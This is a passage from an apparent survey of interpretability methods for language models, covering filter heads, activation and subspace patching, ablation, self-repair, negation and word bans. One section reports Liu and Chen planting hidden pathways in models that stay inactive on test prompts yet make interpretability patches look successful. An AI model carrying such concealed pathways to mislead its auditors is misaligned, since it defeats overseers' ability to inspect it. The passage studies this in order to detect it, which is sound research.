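The filter heads are clearly necessary for selecting an item, but random heads are a weak control because most of them are outside the middle layers. Function vector heads, which carry information about what task a prompt demonstrates, are a better control because they are concentrated in similar layers. Disabling 79 of them reduced accuracy on the first task only to 88.3%. The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 0.4%, far below the 17% expected from guessing among six letters, so disabling the filter heads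 may also have disrupted the form of the answer.

Counting depends much less on these heads. One reason may be that attention weights sum to 1, so a head that divides its attention equally between two vehicles adds the average of their value vectors, and the average for three vehicles would be much the same. Sen Sharma and colleagues think counting needs further components, which they did not identify.

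*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) suggests that the model may keep a running count in the states of recent items. The experimenters copied the states of the last eight items of one sequence into another sequence of a different length, then added new items. In 10 of 13 cases, the model's answer equaled the first sequence's count plus the number of new items. The test was small, and the model was counting all the items rather than only the vehicles.

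Patching had little effect when the task was to check whether a list contains a member of a category, even with heads selected on that task. The model apparently has another way to detect that a list contains a kitchen appliance, without first picking out the appliance.

Attention can select several matching items at once. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes heads that do this in a vision-language model. When four of six panels contained the requested shape, 80% of these heads' attention to the image fell on those four. That is only moderately selective, because an even spread over the panels would give 67%. The heads' output vectors are clearer evidence. A probe could use them to classify panels as matching or not with 97.7% accuracy, and they represented the first match about as strongly as the others.

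### When the question comes first

If the prompt asks for a fruit before giving the list, the model can check whether each item is a fruit as it processes that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two orders, question first and list first, to eager and lazy evaluation in programming. An eager program computes a result as soon as it can, while a lazy one computes it only when the result is needed.

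Llama-70B answered 99.3% of the object questions correctly whether the question came first or last, so its accuracy doesn't reveal any change in method. But patching the filter heads' queries between two question-first prompts had almost no effect. In Gemma-27B, the score was 0.055, compared with 0.824 when the question came last.

If the model marks matching items in advance, removing the marks should cause errors. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the states at each item with states for the same word from a neutral text. These states carried the word's meaning but no information about whether it matched the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came before the items but remained at 96% when it came after them.

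They then tried to make the model choose an item by planting a mark on it. Suppose the list is again "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone". The destination prompt asks for the vehicle and the source prompt for the fruit. The experiment makes two changes:

1. It copies the states at the last two tokens from the source run into the destination run at one layer.
2. It replaces the states at every item, in all layers, with states from runs on the same list with other questions. For " Watch", the other question is one that a watch satisfies. For each remaining item, it is one that the item does not satisfy.

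Only " Watch" is now marked, although it doesn't fit the question in either the source or the destination prompt. When the first change was made in early or middle layers, the model still systematically answered with the marked item.

Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated this with the question last and found that the second change made almost no difference. This comparison adds little because, when the same list comes first in every run, the later question cannot affect the states at the list items, and swapping identical states changes nothing. The neutral-text experiment is the better control because it replaced the states with different ones and the model still answered correctly.

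The two methods also overlap. When a query from a question-first prompt was placed in a question-last prompt, it still made the model choose the target in 39.8% of cases. Filter heads therefore keep part of the request even when the marks mostly determine the answer. Testing only one order could wrongly suggest that the model has only one way to use a category.

### Specific and general categories across layers

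Filter heads show where a model uses a requested class, but not where it stores information about bagels or bread. *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) used patching to test whether models store specific concepts in earlier layers than general ones.

One of their source prompts is "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel", and the destination prompt is "The color of a cherry is". They replaced the state at "cherry" with the state at "Bagel", one layer at a time, and measured how much the logit of "brown" rose. For each noun, they took the five layers with the largest effects and averaged the layer numbers, weighted by a softmax over the effects. For example, if replacing the state at layers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 raised the logit by 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the average would be about layer 5. They call this number the centre of gravity. A concept's centre of gravity is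 the mean over its nouns.

The data covered 892 nouns in 241 concepts, which the language model Grok-3 had arranged into hierarchies. The table shows how often a specific concept had an earlier centre of gravity than the more general concept directly above it:

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
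| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Almeida and colleagues summarise this as 61–78%, but that range covers only 12 of the 18 results. Specific concepts do tend to come first, since the figure would be about 50% if the order were unrelated to the hierarchy. Food is the only category in which all six models show this tendency clearly. The percentages don't measure how much earlier the specific concepts come, which could be ten layers or a fraction of one.

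"Stored" is also a stronger claim than the method can support. The patch transfers a property, such as a bagel's colour, rather than membership of a class. Some source prompts also contain the answer. For example, the answer paired with "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" is "yellow", so attention heads could have copied the colour from the sentence into the state at "turmeric". A patch also stops working once later positions have copied the relevant information from the original noun. The centre of gravity may therefore partly reflect when the model reads a noun's properties rather than where it stores them.

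Patching single heads gave no consistent order. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is spread over several heads, but patching one head at a time may instead have been too weak, as in the search for filter heads.

### Passing a property from dogs to corgis

A category is also useful for inference. If all dogs have some property, so do corgis. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether four models make this kind of inference, using questions like "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models can't rely on facts learned in training.

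A model asked whether a corgi is a kind of dog could check category membership or judge how similar the two are. These methods often give the same answer, but not always. In one similarity measure, based on which of three things people pick as the odd one out, "bird" is more similar to "bee" (0.92) than to "penguin" (0.82). Rodriguez and colleagues therefore included similar and dissimilar pairs both inside and outside each category.

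With this measure, the models' answers matched the true categories in 79–85% of cases. But their preference for "yes" also rose with similarity (a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7), so they were more likely to extend a property to similar things, even those that were not members of the category.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for where this judgement is made using distributed alignment search, a form of patching that replaces only part of a state. Training first finds a subspace, or set of directions in the state, where copying the component from the source prompt to the destination prompt changes the answer as intended. For example, the destination prompt might ask whether a property of birds extends to orchids, and the source prompt whether it extends to robins. If the subspace encodes whether the second item is a kind of the first, copying that component should change the answer from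 "no" to "yes".

Patching the best subspaces produced the expected answer in 80–85% of cases. These subspaces were near the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10–20 in Gemma-2-9B. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the patches to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was lower, so the training had not simply forced an arbitrary result.

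Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the subspaces on pairs where category and similarity conflict, such as "bird" with "bee" or "penguin". Accuracy fell to 63–67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When similarity was measured using word senses in text, accuracy fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. They conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' representations.

The drop also has a simpler explanation. The models themselves make more mistakes on the conflicting pairs, and the test scores answers against the true category, so even a patch that perfectly transferred the model's judgement would transfer those mistakes and score lower. In either case, the model doesn't seem to base its answer on a clean yes-or-no category at this point.

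### Backup heads and unnatural states

Patching can miss a component that matters, because when one head's output changes, other heads sometimes compensate and the answer stays the same. Researchers can address this by patching several heads together, as the trained mask does, and then disabling them as a separate test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also recommends testing new prompts and patching unrelated states for comparison. Researchers have studied negation with a related technique, path patching, which changes only the signal between chosen components.

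A patch can also appear to work for the wrong reason, because it combines parts of two runs into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the states for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They also measured this kind of divergence in real models with several common methods.

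Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on the later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that ordinary text leaves inactive, like the extra neuron that fired only above 10 in the invented model described earlier. As a partial remedy, they trained subspace patches with an added term that keeps the patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering the patches' accuracy.

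Even when patched activations are close to natural states, a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

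On a task about choosing "he" or "she", using distance from natural states to identify misleading patches gave an AUC of only 0.21–0.46. This is below chance, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

Their own test repeats the patched run while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test identified misleading patches with an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUC was 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations helped in some cases, but no version was reliable.

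Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on one grammar task relied on such neurons, but Liu and Chen had deliberately made this case hard by preventing the patches from using the directions that normally carry the information.

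Sen Sharma and colleagues' patches also create a mixture that never occurs naturally, in which 79 queries select for a fruit while thousands of others select for a vehicle. But each query comes from a real run, except where they averaged or added queries. The ablation supports the same conclusion without inserting anything from another prompt.

### Dormant pathways

Training a subspace makes misleading patches more likely, because the training can search for any direction that gives the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this works in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, it computes

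$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also contains the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose we patch from a run with $x=5$ into one with $x=1$, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch changes both units equally. The hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the run with $x=5$, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, the only one the network normally uses.

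Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads about a trip to the store by Mary and John, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", and has to continue with "Mary". They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, trying to make the model say "John". The metric is the share of Mary's logit lead that the patch removes, so above 100% "John" is ahead on average:

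| What the patch replaced | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction among its neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction outside the null space | 127.5% | 63.1% |

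Makelov and colleagues found two warning signs for the trained direction in the feed-forward layer. It had a large effect even though replacing the whole layer did not help at all, and most of that effect disappeared when they removed the component that cannot reach the output. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The researchers recommend such comparisons for any subspace patch, and consider the residual stream a safer place to look than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

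In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations, not illusions. When they apply the second check to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine, the unit loses 80% of its effect, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on Wu and colleagues keeping the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length restores the output to 5. But the misleading direction then passes the check too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect that output. The small network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

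Liu and Chen planted such shortcuts in models and found that training subspace patches readily finds them. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the trained patches' successes came mostly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

The mask for filter heads leaves less room for this because it can only keep or replace whole queries. Sen Sharma and colleagues also trained a finer mask over parts of the queries in all heads. It transferred less well, scoring 0.627 on objects and 0.420 on professions. Restricting it to the filter heads raised the scores to 0.766 and 0.752.

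### Choosing what to measure

The disagreement over GPT-2 is partly about the metric. Wu and colleagues count a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as finding nothing, because the model answers correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task. A component can matter even if patching it only halves the top answer's lead and never changes the answer, because patching three such components together would change it.

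For categories, the top answer shows whether a patch is strong enough to change the model's answer, while logits reveal smaller contributions. But the target's logit alone doesn't explain how often the target becomes the top answer. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' results, the target's logit rose almost as much for landmarks as for professions (7.02 against 7.33), yet the target became the top item far less often for landmarks. Recording the logits of all the items would show whether the original answer had a larger lead or the patch had also raised the target's competitors.

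A patch can succeed on every example without transferring a category. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports patches between texts about different emotions. Activations from a text about rage helped models recognise grief in another text, with a success rate of 100% in three models. The patch seems to have indicated that the text was emotional, and the models then identified the emotion from the text itself. Researchers can detect this by patching from the wrong category, which should produce that category's answer if the activations carry the category. The filter-head experiments include this control, because the copied query specifies a different category from the destination prompt, and the model selects the item that fits the copied query.

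## Removing components: how models process "not an amphibian"

When a researcher ablates a component, later layers still receive some vector in place of its output. That vector determines what the ablation removes.

### What each form of ablation removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including any part that is the same in every text, and later layers may depend on that constant part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues later used to test subspace patching.

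They switched to mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what these prompts have in common and removes what varies. For example, if a head outputs a name, averaging over sentences with many different names removes the particular name but keeps the information that it is a name.

The reference prompts therefore should not all share the information being removed. Every sentence in this task repeats one of its names, and an average over such sentences would keep that clue, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, to remove a request for a fruit, a researcher should average over prompts that ask for fruits, vehicles and tools, because an average over fruit prompts alone would keep the request.

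Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output from one other prompt, so the replacement is a vector that the component actually produces. The result depends heavily on which prompt is chosen, so *The Hydra Effect* uses 15 replacements for each test.

Researchers can also leave a head in place and restrict where it attends. Attention knockout stops one position from attending to chosen others. For example, it can stop the final position from attending to " amphibian". Zhou and colleagues use a stricter version, the attention sink, in which a position can attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker that carries no information about the text. The head can still process the current position, but it can't bring in information from elsewhere. The ablation of filter heads worked in much the same way.

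Zhou and colleagues chose this method partly because it should disturb the model little. In six models, the last token already gave 64–80% of its attention to the first token and itself, averaged over all heads. The disturbance may be larger in the heads that matter. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to " amphibian", 20% to the first token and 10% to the current one. The sink removes the attention to " amphibian", and the softmax rescales the other two weights to 67% and 33%, so the current token's weight more than triples.

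### Why later layers can compensate

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure how much the rest of the model makes up for an ablated head. They call this self-repair and define it as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta c$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta c$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to it. If the head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

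Part of it comes from the final normalisation. The state is usually shorter without the head's output, so the scale falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and the remaining logits grow:

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta c$$

If the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling, which can't change which token ranks first, accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

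Later neurons may also stop cancelling the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by 0.3.

Other heads can also take over the task. In GPT-2 small, "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, backup heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name. *Copy Suppression* reports that backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, which would explain why they act only when the name movers are missing. *The Hydra Effect* describes a similar takeover between whole attention layers in a model trained without dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the cause of that takeover.

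### Neurons for six cultures

Random controls help show that an ablation's effect depends on which components a researcher removes, not only on how many. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) used them to test neurons for a broad category, the culture a text comes from. The texts covered six cultures, each with its own language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

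For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on texts from each culture. They divided these six rates by their sum to get shares $p_m$, and then computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{6} p_m \log p_m$$

A neuron active equally often on tokens from all six cultures has an entropy of 1.79. A neuron active on 60% of Danish tokens and 1% of tokens from each of the other five cultures has an entropy of 0.39. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which was 4,588 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

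Setting a culture's neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity on new texts from that culture and hardly changed it on texts from other cultures. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

Setting a culture's neurons to zero has little effect on other cultures partly because of how the neurons were selected. A neuron for Danish culture is rarely active on Persian texts, so setting it to zero there changes little. The random neurons avoid this problem but have the same weakness as the random heads in the filter-head experiment. Namazifard and Galke matched them to the culture neurons only in number, not by layer, and the culture neurons were mostly in the upper layers.

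The culture neurons might respond to language rather than culture, so Namazifard and Galke used Wikipedia to find neurons specific to each language and excluded them. On average, 57% of the culture neurons remained. Ablating only these in Llama 3.1 8B still produced about 76% of the effect of ablating all the culture neurons. However, a neuron counted as language-specific only if its entropy was in the lowest 1%, so some of the remaining neurons may be almost as selective for language. The experiment shows that the model uses these neurons to predict the texts, but can't fully separate Danish culture from the Danish language.

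### Right about half the time

Zhou and colleagues used ablation to study a category that the model has to avoid. They wrote or generated 162 questions about animals, sports, materials, countries and other subjects, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not" in place of "indeed". Each version has one correct answer, " frog" for the first and " dog" for the second. The model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher logit than the other answer, regardless of the logits of other tokens.

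They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the logits in the right direction:

$$z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{frog}}\ \text{(with "not")} \;>\; z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{frog}}\ \text{(with "indeed")}$$

If the difference is −4 with "indeed" and −1 with "not", the model still prefers " frog" on the negated prompt but counts as sensitive. The table gives the results for six base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers cut late attention.

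| Model | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Sensitivity | Negated prompts correct with late attention cut | Cut starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
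| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the high sensitivity that the models process negation internally even when they answer wrongly. But sensitivity would also be high if "not" merely made the model less certain. If "not" halved every difference between logits, for example, a difference of −4 would become −2, which counts as a move in the right direction. Sensitivity would then equal accuracy on the affirmative prompts, which is 92–97% and close to the observed sensitivity. As a check, Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with arbitrary tokens, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because arbitrary tokens have no consistent difference that could shrink.

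The accuracy on negated prompts is better evidence. A model that ignored "not" would keep answering " frog" and be right only about 4–8% of the time, and halving the differences would not change that. The models scored 45–58%, so "not" reverses the order of the two answers in roughly half the pairs. Averaging the logits of several correct and several incorrect answers gave similar results, with 53–64% of negated prompts correct.

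### Shortcut heads

To find out why the models so often fail, Zhou and colleagues applied the attention sink to every layer from a chosen layer onwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, starting at layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other models improved by 8 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on affirmative prompts changed little.

The proposed explanation is that late attention heads take a shortcut, promoting words associated with " amphibian" whether or not "not" comes before it. Suppose the earlier layers put " frog" 4 points ahead of " dog" on the affirmative prompt, and " dog" 1 point ahead of " frog" on the negated one. If the late heads then add 2 points to " frog" in both cases, the model answers " frog" both times. Removing those heads would correct the answer to the negated prompt without changing the answer to the affirmative one.

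The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Still, every model improved, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. The models still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so the shortcut doesn't explain every failure.

The shortcut seems to develop early. In versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. The model may have first learned that "amphibian" goes with "frog" and only later how "not" changes the answer.

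This experiment disables every head in a layer at once, so it doesn't show which individual heads are "shortcut heads". Results for single heads may also depend on the dataset. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that disabling heads such as head 11 in layer 5 made GPT-2 small handle negation worse on the paper's own prompts but better on another dataset, xNot360.

### From "not" to the answer

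When the model handles "not" correctly, the process seems to begin at the word that "not" applies to. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on the state at the last token of Y, the excluded category. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers distinguished negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly by layer 4. An attention head must have brought the information there from "not". The result doesn't show that the model uses this information, since a head that copies the previous word in any text would produce the same result.

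Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, provide causal evidence for a similar route, using questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" They replaced the information that attention carries from "not" to "the capital of" with its counterpart from the other version of the question. In layers 8–11 of Gemma 3 12B, this shifted the preference between the original and the new answer by 15% of the full effect of "not". Replacing the information that goes directly from "not" to the final position shifted it by only 1.3%. *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) also reports that Gemma 3 and Qwen3 first combine "not" with the relation, then pass the result to the final position in middle-to-late layers.

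In Llama-3.1-8B, the next step takes place near layer 14. Zhou and colleagues applied the attention sink at the final position in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they applied it around layer 14 and rose when they applied it around layer 17, as expected if the shortcut acts around layer 17. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers, but the sink is the cleaner test because the replacement also adds support for " frog".

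Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to read what attention adds to the final position. The promoted tokens included "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues take these as signs that the model constructs a "not Y", which later layers turn into an answer.

To find those later layers, the researchers computed how much each component adds to the logit of " dog" minus the logit of " frog", and subtracted the component's contribution on the affirmative prompt. Feed-forward layers from about layer 17 to layer 25 stood out. The researchers split the outputs of these layers into sparse autoencoder latents and inspected about 50 latents for each of roughly 20 prompts.

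They could interpret only 13 latents, from 8 of the prompts. For operating systems that are not open source, for example, a latent in layer 21 promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For the other prompts, either the latents made no sense or the effect came from the part of the vector that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. The evidence for this last step is therefore a small set of selected examples. A Windows latent could also be active in any text about Windows, so it shows how the model promotes an answer but not how it excludes open-source systems.

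### Earlier evidence for suppression

Earlier studies of attention heads had mostly found evidence of suppression. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name they attend to, even when that name is the right answer. They called these heads "negative name movers" and suggested that the heads keep the model from being too confident.

*Copy Suppression* explains what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which helps make "war" the top prediction.

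The head's weights show the same pattern for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary. When the head attends to one of these tokens, that token is among the ten it lowers most. An ablation that kept this behaviour and removed everything else the head does preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text.

Copy suppression heads respond whenever the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, whether or not the text contains "not". They show that transformers can learn to suppress specific tokens. But they are weak evidence that a model handles a negated category this way, because they would not lower the probability of " frog", which does not appear in "not an amphibian".

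### Is construction stronger or easier to read?

To compare construction and suppression, Zhou and colleagues listed the ten tokens that attention promoted most at the final position in each of layers 10–18 for each negated prompt. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked any tokens related to "not Y" and found at least one for over 80% of the prompts. Among the tokens that attention suppressed most, it found words related to Y for over 30% of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

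The peak at layer 14 is good evidence that these tokens are related to negation, because the sink is independent evidence for the same layer. The gap between 80% and 30% is harder to interpret because a prompt counts if just one token out of 90 matches. If matches were independent, per-token match rates of 1.8% and 0.4% would be enough to reach 80% and 30%, respectively.

The two searches also differed in difficulty. Words related to "Asia" form a fairly small group, while "not in Asia" fits the name of any place on another continent. The annotator could also accept properties incompatible with Y and concepts that strongly imply "not Y". The annotator would probably find more examples of promotion even if attention promoted and suppressed with equal force.

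Suppressed tokens may be harder to interpret in general. Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens promoted by the latents they interpreted fitted a concept, but the most suppressed tokens mostly made no sense. They take this as further support for construction, but it could equally mean that looking at the lowest-ranked tokens is a poor way to detect suppression.

A sentence about gases might promote "solid" with or without "not", so the promoted tokens also need to be compared with those for the affirmative prompts. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the annotator finds such words when the prompt contains "indeed". If it found them nearly as often, they would be weak evidence that the model constructs "not Y".

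A count of prompts also doesn't measure how much each mechanism contributes. A better test, based on the table of predictions for the rival mechanisms, is to measure how attention near layer 14 changes the average logits of mammals, amphibians and unrelated words between the two prompts. Cutting attention at layer 14 removes both mechanisms, so it doesn't separate them.

### Suppression that the logit lens would miss

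Yoon and colleagues found a form of suppression that wouldn't appear in Zhou and colleagues' counts. In Gemma 3 12B, head 13 in layer 31 normally attends to words like "Spain" and promotes the original answer, "Madrid". When the question contains "not" and the model changes its answer, the head's attention to these words falls from 36% to 9%. "Madrid" loses support but need not appear among the suppressed tokens, so one can see the loss only by comparing the runs with and without "not".

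Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and promote cities in general. Feed-forward neurons then promote particular cities, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues reset these neurons to their values from the question without "not". This weakened the preference for the new answer more than resetting random neurons from the same layers did.

The neurons tend to promote the same few members of a category, whatever the original answer was. This provides an alternative to "Madrid", but the neurons don't seem to construct the set of answers that remains once Madrid is excluded. If one of the promoted members is also the original answer, the model is more likely to repeat it.

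The state at the final position supports this account. Yoon and colleagues compared how "not" changes this state in different questions. In layer 22, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean, and subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The model thus seems to receive much the same signal for any negated question. But at a cosine similarity of 0.85, the part of a change perpendicular to the mean is about half as long as the whole change, and it could contain information specific to the question. These questions also exclude one known answer, while Zhou and colleagues' prompts about amphibians exclude a whole class.

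Models often failed on these questions too. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that the models had answered correctly without "not". The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, and more often when they had been confident in it. This may be partly because some of the questions are odd enough that a reader might take the "not" for a mistake. When the models changed their answers, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right type.

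In the failures, the same mechanism was active but weaker, with the layer-31 head's attention falling only from 38% to 17%. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened each part of the mechanism in these cases. Removing what the selected heads took from words like "Spain" reduced the share of repeated answers only from 100% to 95%. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced it to 59%. These results support the view that promotion matters more than suppression, using intervention instead of a count of readable words. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because Yoon and colleagues had chosen them for their estimated effect on the answer and the heads only for how much their attention changed.

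The model repeats its answer whenever the support for it exceeds the correction, so failures can come both from a correction that is too weak, as Yoon and colleagues argue, and from a shortcut that is too strong, as Zhou and colleagues argue. To test whether a larger correction would be enough, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to exaggerate the change that "not" already caused in its logits. On five benchmarks outside the training data, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%.

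## Telling a model to avoid a word or topic

A prompt can also forbid a word. While testing GPT-5.5 in its coding agent Codex, OpenAI's staff noticed that the model mentioned goblins oddly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this to a reward signal in training and describes the company's stopgap, an extra instruction in the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

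Telling a model to avoid a word or topic differs from the negation in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "not" changes which answers are true, so " dog" becomes correct. If a user asks for the capital of France and adds "Do not use the word Paris", the true answer is still Paris, but the model is not allowed to give it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) draws the same distinction.

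The amphibian prompt also names a class without containing " frog", the word the model should avoid, whereas a ban usually contains the forbidden word. Including the word can make it more active in the model, but also lets copy suppression heads attend to it and lower its logit.

### What naming the word does

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tried to build a steering vector that excludes a word w. They took the model's states on requests that ended with an instruction like "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and subtracted its states on the same requests without the instruction. The resulting vector promoted w instead. Subtracting a vector for "include the word w" did make the model use the word less.

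The first vector is less paradoxical than it seems, because only the prompts with the instruction contain w. The difference between the two sets of prompts therefore includes the mention of the word as well as the ban, and we can't conclude from it that a model that reads the whole instruction becomes more likely to use the word.

Telling Llama-2-7b-chat not to say a word can be very effective. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked the model to complete sentences like "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding either the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, "Florida". Both prompts contain a ban, so comparing them isolates the effect of forbidding the right answer, which lowered that answer's odds more than 1,000-fold on average. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 96% to about 2%.

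They then split the final state into the outputs of 1,057 components. Copying 35 of these outputs from the run that forbids the right answer into the other run reproduced the full suppression. Most of the 35 components are attention heads. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 20% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% for the remaining heads. These ten heads tend to make whatever word they attend to less likely in the output.

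These heads can also make a word less likely when the prompt mentions it without forbidding it. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model answered "California" with a probability of 96%. The probability fell to 18% when the researchers also described the assistant as "from California" in that prompt.

### When the ban fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a ban fails in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts each have one natural answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the". For each prompt, Rana first calculated how likely the model is to give this answer without a ban:

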